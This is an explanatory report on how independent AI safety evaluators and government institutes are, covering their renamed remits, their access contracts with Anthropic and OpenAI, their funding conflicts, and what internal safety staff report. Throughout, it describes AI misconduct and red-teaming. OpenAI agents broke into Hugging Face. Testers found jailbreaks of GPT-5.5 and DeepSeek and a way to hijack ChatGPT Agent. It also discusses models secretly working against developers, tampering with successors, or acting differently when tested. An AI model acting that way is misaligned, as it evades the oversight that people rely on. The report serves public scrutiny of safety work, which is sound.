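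Other developers may conclude that refusing is too damaging. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to build safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. If they are right, developers that the Pentagon has never threatened may leave such safeguards out of the first drafts of their contracts. Outsiders would find that change very hard to detect, because no one would have refused anything and there would be no earlier clause for comparison.

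### Two institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The British government said its institute would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI. The American institute, part of NIST, was to develop the science of AI safety, including guidance for AI companies and ways to test their models.

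Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The table compares their remits, funding and access to models.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Topics dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as the stated aim; fairness |
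| Topics added | More work on crime, such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Foreign AI models and hidden "backdoors" in them; opposing burdensome foreign regulation |
| Topics kept | Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce that preceded it; now £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
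| Agreements with developers | Voluntary access before release | OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 |

Leadership changed less in Britain than in the United States. The AI Security Institute still has its original chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, and its chief strategy officer has been there from the beginning. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise the prime minister on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office and four months before it was renamed.

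Although both institutes belong to governments, they depend on developers for early access, as outside evaluators do. The AI Security Institute also has close ties to the companies. Its vice-chair once led OpenAI's governance team, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. It both tests companies' models and helps the companies make them safer. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that these two jobs should be kept separate.

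### What the institutes published before and after

The British institute published work on bias before it was renamed. In February 2024 it described a test in which AI models gave different career advice depending on the user's sex and social class. Three months later it published fuller results for five models, which covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous action and resistance to misuse, but not bias. The institute may therefore have moved away from studying bias well before Kyle, as minister, told it to. That would be a small case of mission drift, though two publications are too few to be sure.

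When Kyle announced the new name, he said the institute's work would not change. This has been roughly true, except for its work on bias. The AI Security Institute's examples of its current research include cyber misuse, the alignment and control of AI systems, and whether AI could evade human control. They also include how AI might influence people's views, so the institute has not abandoned social questions altogether. Kyle presented crime as a major part of the new remit, but it is not among these examples except where it overlaps with cyber misuse. In July 2025 the institute launched a grant programme of more than £15 million for work on alignment, which includes research on AI systems with the wrong goals. This suggests that the new name did not redirect the institute as much as its critics feared.

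That programme has its own conflict of interest, because its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A government institute that evaluates Anthropic's models was also working with Anthropic to fund research, so the institute should disclose how it chose the winners. The companies' involvement doesn't show that they influenced any grant.

The institute has also published findings that developers would not have welcomed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. In April 2026 it found a method, which took experts six hours to develop, that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious hacking requests in its test. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

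The same month, the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This was a serious warning, but it is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than the finding about GPT-5.5. Anthropic was itself telling customers how good Mythos was at hacking, and a developer may be happy for a government to confirm that its model is powerful. Findings of failed safeguards are a better test of whether an evaluator can publish bad news, because they are harder for a developer to use in advertising.

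The American institute's published work changed more. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 it published its first major evaluation as CAISI, which tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

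CAISI continued to test American models, but the public saw less of the results. By May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies disclosed some of its findings. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found a way to take control of computers ChatGPT Agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within a day. This work is useful and is good evidence that safety testing continued after the name change. But when developers announce the findings, they can choose which flaws to make public.

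CAISI's criticism of DeepSeek could reflect national loyalty, a tendency to criticise foreign companies and protect American ones. It could also reflect resource dependence, which predicts harsher reports on open-weight models like DeepSeek's. Researchers could test which explanation is better by examining how CAISI reports on American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which it included in the DeepSeek comparison. Full reports on the weaknesses of such models would point to dependence on access, whereas using them only to make Chinese models look worse would point to national loyalty.

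### Ministers' reasons and democratic control

Kyle called the new name a "logical next step" that would help the government use AI to grow the economy. On the same day, his department signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the explicit removal of bias from the remit. His criticism matters in practice because a government that uses AI in public services needs to know whether the AI treats some citizens worse than others.

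Some critics suspected that Britain also wanted to please Washington. Three days before the renaming, US Vice-President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The timing makes the suspicion plausible, but the British government had its own reasons to court AI companies, including slow economic growth.

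Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that CAISI's standards would no longer limit innovators. Earlier in 2025, WIRED had reported that NIST told its research partners to stop mentioning AI safety and fairness and to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Researchers told the magazine they feared that discriminatory models would reach the public unchecked.

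A public institute has no right to keep its original mission against the wishes of an elected government. Trump's party promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and it won. Lutnick then publicly announced a new purpose for the institute. This is an open revision of the mission rather than drift, even if the new mission is worse, because voters and legislators know whom to blame and can change it back.

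However, an election does not authorise everything officials do afterwards. Softening a finding because a developer complained would be co-optation if CAISI did it, since no minister had openly told it to serve that company. An institute would also be drifting if it quietly stopped testing for loss of control while its remit still listed the topic. Publishing the number and subjects of all evaluations, including confidential ones, would make such changes easier to notice without revealing how to misuse a model.

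In Britain, the change to the institute's legal powers is the hardest to defend as democratic redirection. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said he would make their voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The AI Security Institute is still part of his former department, and its description of its resources mentions access to models but no legal right to demand it. Voters had been told to expect a stronger institute, and no minister has announced that the plan was dropped with anything like the publicity given to the institute's new name.

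In the United States, responsibility for testing models may be moving to a more secretive body. Broadband Breakfast describes a June 2026 executive order under which the NSA runs voluntary tests of models before release. OpenAI has said it would support federal testing, possibly through CAISI. The NSA has more hacking experience than CAISI and may find more flaws, but it is an intelligence agency, so the public would probably learn even less about what it finds.

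## Evaluators' contracts, funding and published findings

If governments publish less about the models they test, the public has to rely more on evaluators outside government. What they can publish depends on contracts that few outsiders see. Some of the terms became public in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies and then had to settle who would control the results.

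### METR's change of role

METR ran its early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic under non-disclosure agreements. It had to explain that the pilots were not audits, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR said its top priority was the science of evaluations, and that it could succeed without becoming an auditor because governments, companies' own teams or other evaluators could use its methods.

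By November 2026, METR had changed its description of its role to studying AI agents to understand "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". It now publishes assessments of developers as well as research on measurement. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) was a step towards this role, announcing a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR's *Featured Research* lists at least six publications from partnerships with developers between October 2025 and August 2026.

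METR's new work looks like growth rather than drift. METR announced it openly, and had said at the time of the pilots that it might take on third-party evaluations. It can now publish the kind of results it once had to keep private. If its partners had made it less willing to criticise them, METR would more likely have moved the other way, from judging companies to studying uncontroversial methods.

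But the new role makes METR more dependent on developers. Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it, but only the developer can show METR how it monitors the AI agents its own staff use. Four of the six publications concern Anthropic alone, so METR would lose much of this work if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

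Apollo, which tests whether models might secretly work against their developers, argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. Still, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI and were not a product on sale, which supports Apollo's argument.

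On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

### The October talks

Amodei also said that embedded evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited by Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another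 at the same time.

Both measures could make evaluations worse. Employees are less likely to describe a safety problem while a company observer is listening, and there are few experts to divide between developers. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers instead let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

By then Anthropic had become more flexible. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that it could not veto METR's findings. As recently as September, when METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

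The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions with evaluators, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. However, Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a developer can label the most important evidence confidential, such a contract lets it keep that evidence out of a report without needing the right to approve the whole report.

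Reuters had not yet published its story on 8 October, so embarrassment over it can't explain why Anthropic moved, though reporters' questions might have helped. Emerson's theory of dependence suggests another reason. Once Amodei had named METR in a public pledge, Anthropic needed METR's agreement to make the pledge credible, and METR had its own money, so it could refuse. Evaluators had also joined together, as Emerson suggested weaker parties do. They published a letter of minimum conditions on 18 September, which more than 200 researchers eventually signed.

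### What Anthropic agreed

On 15 October, Reuters described the three tiers of access under which Anthropic's evaluators work. Anthropic's agreement with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, came a month earlier. A dash in the table marks a term missing from the news reports on these deals.

| | First tier: SecureBio | Second tier | Third tier: METR | Accenture's Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
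| Payer | – | – | METR, from donations | Anthropic |
| Access | Limited | More information than the first tier | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| Scope | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | Risks, incidents and company practices | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended |
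| Duration | – | – | – | Spending planned over five years |
| Approval | Anthropic must approve publication | Not needed | Not needed | Probably needed, as for other new firms |
| Redaction | – | Yes, but the evaluator can challenge it publicly | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge it publicly | – |

METR has by far the best terms. Six of its employees have hardware and office space from Anthropic, and they can publicly question a redaction as long as they don't reveal the redacted information.

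SecureBio's position is weaker than its published rules suggest, because Anthropic can refuse to approve publication altogether in its first tier. Anthropic may never do so, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

Anthropic attributed the difference to experience, saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. It said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Waiting is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in the review that will decide its future terms. Anthropic's explanation will be much more credible if SecureBio publishes a harsh review and then receives better terms.

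### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | – | METR, from donations | – | – |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Models' internal workings |
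| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |
| Approval | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | OpenAI says it seeks none over full reports | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | – |
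| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

The entries on redaction for METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based on what OpenAI described to Reuters as its standard practice. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.

The rule on attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that something is true, could keep important information from readers. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from records, it can publish the fact, though OpenAI may redact the evidence. If Apollo can't confirm it and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something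 was missing, but not whether it was trivial or serious.

The rule also protects OpenAI from rumours, since employees can be wrong about what happened in another team. But it lets the company judge claims about its own conduct whenever outsiders can't find independent proof. Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things.

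Mowshowitz is glad the pilots exist, because nobody forced OpenAI to agree to them, but he says they don't meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main task in Amodei's original pledge. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the one METR proposed, although METR can set its own priorities within it.

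METR's work at the two companies will allow an unusually good comparison, because its donors are the same in both cases but it has broad access to one company and narrow access to the other. If its reports on OpenAI turn out to be less informative, the source of its funding can't be the reason.

None of the teams embedded under the September pledges appears to have published a report by the start of December 2026. Apollo's four-month term should run until about March 2027. METR published two reports on Anthropic in November, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme.

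### Payment and other business

METR can more easily refuse developers' money because it raises so much elsewhere. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* says METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. If a developer stopped working with METR, METR would lose access and free tokens but no income.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive a fair market price, as they would in larger and older industries, at least until a better system exists. Apollo accepts payment for its evaluations but refuses fees that depend on the result, and it refuses grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest.

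There is a good practical argument for payment, because there may be too few evaluators to do the work if they can accept only philanthropic funding. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years. METR's $71 million is about 7 per cent of Anthropic's share alone, and few evaluators could raise even that much from donors.

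An evaluator that charges a developer can lose its fee and its access at the same time. Apollo's rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Gujarat's factories could also choose more lenient auditors, although Apollo's insistence on a market price would at least prevent the underpriced audits that were common there.

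Accenture has other business with Anthropic, which the two companies have run as a joint group since December 2025. A report that Claude was unsafe could damage that business even if Anthropic paid Accenture the same fee whatever the findings, so a rule about fees would not address this risk.

The evaluators wrote in their September letter that, to be "meaningfully independent", an embedded evaluator should not belong to or answer to a developer, should have no other significant commercial business with it, and should accept no reward that depends on the findings. METR's refusal of company money and Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result fit the rule on rewards. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on other business. The evaluators had something to gain from that condition, because it would exclude a very large competitor. It is still sensible, given the bias that Moore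 and colleagues found in people who help a client.

Goodfire may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that it values its independence. But the main audience for its work at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may be very useful for safety without being much of an outside check.

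Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from governments or a pooled fund. Either arrangement would weaken the link between a particular developer and its evaluator's income, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling Claude. Public money wouldn't guarantee strict evaluations either, as the results on state bank examiners suggest.

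### Donors and friends

METR's critics think it is less independent than its accounts suggest. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The evidence for the ties to investors differs from the evidence for the ties to staff.

Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged in September 2026 that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos reported the allegation but said it had not evaluated whether it was true. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. The stake could be as large as 0.8 per cent of the company, worth more than $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

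Moskovitz replied that all the shares are in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That addresses the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but the foundation can still give away more money if Anthropic's share price rises. This could influence METR only if METR depended on that money and knew it did. METR's list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose donors METR doesn't name, so a connection is still possible. METR could largely settle the question by publishing the amount and original source of every large gift.

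The claim about staff is better supported because METR itself has made it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

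This is a serious conflict, and replacing donors wouldn't fix it. Results on repeat factory audits by Short and colleagues suggest that familiarity can matter even without friendship. METR could keep people with close friends at Anthropic off its Anthropic team, but embedding the remaining staff would create new friendships there.

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. The lack of secure authority is probably the greater weakness, and it undermines Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

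### The silent exit

METR has described in unusual detail how these relationships influence its work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and each company approved what private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report about the industry. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

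But METR also let each participant leave silently at any time before approving the use of its information. A company that disliked its confidential report could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left. If companies with the worst results were most likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence in it were true.

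METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected this design and smaller decisions during the project. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. One reader commented beneath the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which is the kind of imbalance Emerson's equation describes.

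This admission is some of the best evidence for resource dependence in AI evaluation, because METR made it without any obvious benefit to itself. Avoiding comparisons between developers is harder to defend than leaving out weak and irrelevant claims, which is often good editing, because customers and governments would like to know which developer is the most careless. METR's statement on redactions would not have revealed that it avoided comparisons, since companies had no need to redact comparisons that METR never wrote.

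METR stands by its conclusions and says later assessments should have clearer disclosure standards. The terms it obtained from Anthropic in October are closer to that aim.

### Criticism in spite of dependence

METR has several times embarrassed the companies that give it access, which resource dependence theory predicts it would avoid. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

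Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also said the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research a lot before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account Anthropic's planned changes to its report but reached the same verdict. METR published both versions and recommended that readers use the original.

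METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important area of research. An honest evaluator had to say so if the model really was safe, though a sceptic could say that METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but went easy on its conclusion. The stronger objection is that Anthropic was supposed to make the case for low risk, and METR supplied the missing evidence itself.

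For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine what its agents had done. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written about a serious incident from an incomplete record.

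OpenAI redacted private information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them but admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, which affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The earlier drafts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much stronger the wording would otherwise have been.

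### The November reports on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research and development. The METR team worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, between mid-August and late October 2026. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

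Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI sped up its research so much that two years of progress took one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold, both measures should already have been in place.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

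METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. She wrote in a comment, which appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Her comment shows that a member of METR's staff could criticise Anthropic publicly and bluntly. It doesn't show that METR softened its official view, because the two statements may concern different dates.

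These findings were awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had called for the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. This criticism is stronger evidence of METR's independence than the finding that Anthropic's research had sped up, since investors might be pleased that the company was improving its models so quickly.

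Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which of them depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic also left in enough for readers to learn that it was less confident in its private report than in its public one.

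McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially valuable and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods that speed up research. But it could also justify withholding nearly everything that would help outsiders judge how fast the research is going, and the company that benefits from secrecy decides where to apply it.

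METR said the public now has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. A second evaluator could reduce this problem by reading the full report in confidence and stating whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. It would need different donors and few friends at METR or Anthropic, or the two evaluators might share blind spots. METR's new agreement, under which Anthropic can demand only narrowly defined redactions, should also help. The new wording will have changed little if Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence from METR's next report.

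### Whom evaluations serve

Some critics within the AI safety community consider these contract improvements irrelevant. They argue that evaluations mainly serve developers, because no law forces a company to stop when an outsider finds a danger. A company can publicise a good result and carry on after a bad one. The critics also argue that evaluators use up money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

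These critics also argue that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They say a company that might endanger everybody should have to show that its model is safe, but in practice it can continue until an evaluator shows that the model is dangerous. This matters because an evaluator that finds no danger in five days might have found some in ten.

Developers benefit from evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust in the company's safeguards among the aims of inviting outside experts, along with checking its claims and finding blind spots. Trust is valuable to a company that sells AI, and Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to gain it from inspection even when the inspection changes nothing.

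Defenders reply that lawmakers can more easily require tests that already exist. The United States expanded its powers over drug companies for decades before a 1962 law, passed after public outcry over a disaster, made them prove that their products worked. Evaluators could be preparing the methods that a government would need after a similar shock in AI. Defenders also point to laws that already apply to AI developers, such as the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York.

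The argument about preparation is strong for the science of testing, which was METR's original priority, but weaker for embedded evaluation. A government with legal power to enter a developer's offices wouldn't need to copy METR's contracts. It might learn from them which records to ask for, but it might also pick up habits that evaluators adopted to stay on good terms with companies, such as silent exits.

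METR's reviews of risk reports partly address the complaint about the burden of proof. The developer has to set out its argument for safety, and METR assesses whether the evidence is good enough. METR could make this stricter by refusing to endorse any conclusion the developer hasn't supported, even when METR believes it for other reasons.

Evaluations have also produced information that developers would probably not have volunteered, including the missing answer that Anthropic miscounted and the gap between its private and public estimates. It is harder to show that evaluations have changed a major decision. On the day of METR's November reports, McCandlish promised new steps on safety and security. METR may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision later that month to delay training, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

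## What safety staff report from inside companies

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator's report delayed a release, but a developer's own safety staff may know. They can see how much computing power their projects get and who wins disagreements before a launch. They also have salaries and shares to protect and confidentiality agreements to obey, so their accounts need as much checking as anyone else's.

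### Ethics staff and the launch date

The most detailed interviews are with people who worked on the ethics of technology products. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen were senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The researchers also did fieldwork in the industry and attended meetings where these "ethics owners" shared their experiences.

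At nearly all of those meetings, people discussed how to include a measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. Their companies rewarded employees for revenue, launches and clicks, so time spent preventing harm could count against an employee. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. That argument is persuasive for harms that would embarrass the company, but less so for harms that nobody would trace to it. An executive worried that following rules that rivals ignored would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

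Metcalf and colleagues also point out that companies rarely mention the products they decided not to launch, so people who read about an ethics team's failures in the news may never hear about its biggest successes.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff. Many of the others refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 would not let the researchers record them.

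Colleagues usually welcomed the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the staff mostly had no authority to require changes, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time. Product managers controlled the schedule and tended to resist advice that would delay a launch. Teams often asked for that advice only after they had trained a model, when acting on it was hardest. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

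Performance targets made ethics work harder. An intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by reducing it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Reorganisations could break up the friendships and alliances that ethics staff relied on to get things done.

People who objected took a personal risk. One man left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem appeared just before a launch, and saw nothing that would protect him. Interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds more often felt obliged to speak up.

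Ali and colleagues call this decoupling because the companies had published principles but the results depended on who happened to listen. They also contacted ten product managers they knew to ask about their companies' responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team. But a few interviewees described compulsory reviews of sensitive products and generally liked these reviews, so companies can give this work some authority when they choose to.

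Both studies mostly concern large technology companies and harms such as bias, and the interviews took place before most people had heard of AI safety. A team that works on catastrophic risk may have more influence at a company whose leaders say they fear a catastrophe. Still, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews about five years of research and reports that nearly every paper mentions a lack of organisational support. Staff short of time could test for bias only superficially. Support was even harder to get at start-ups, as resource dependence theory would predict, because a company struggling to survive has little to spare.

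*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the leading AI companies. One employee was impressed that leaders openly discussed the dangers of self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them. Another participant suggested that university researchers who raised the subject could lose their funding. However, company leaders who discuss a danger openly may still release the product on schedule.

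Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The account is several steps removed from the employees, but it makes a specific claim that OpenAI could check against its own messages. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might therefore have helped, although it is easier to design a monitor once you know what it should have caught.

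### OpenAI's closed teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. News reports often shortened this to 20 per cent of the company's computing power, which would have been a much larger promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. It owed the team 20, or an average of five a year. If the company used 250 units in 2026, five units would be 2 per cent of that year's total.

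OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, NBC Los Angeles reported.

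OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. In the replies Axios reported, neither man addressed the complaint about computing power, which was the easiest to check.

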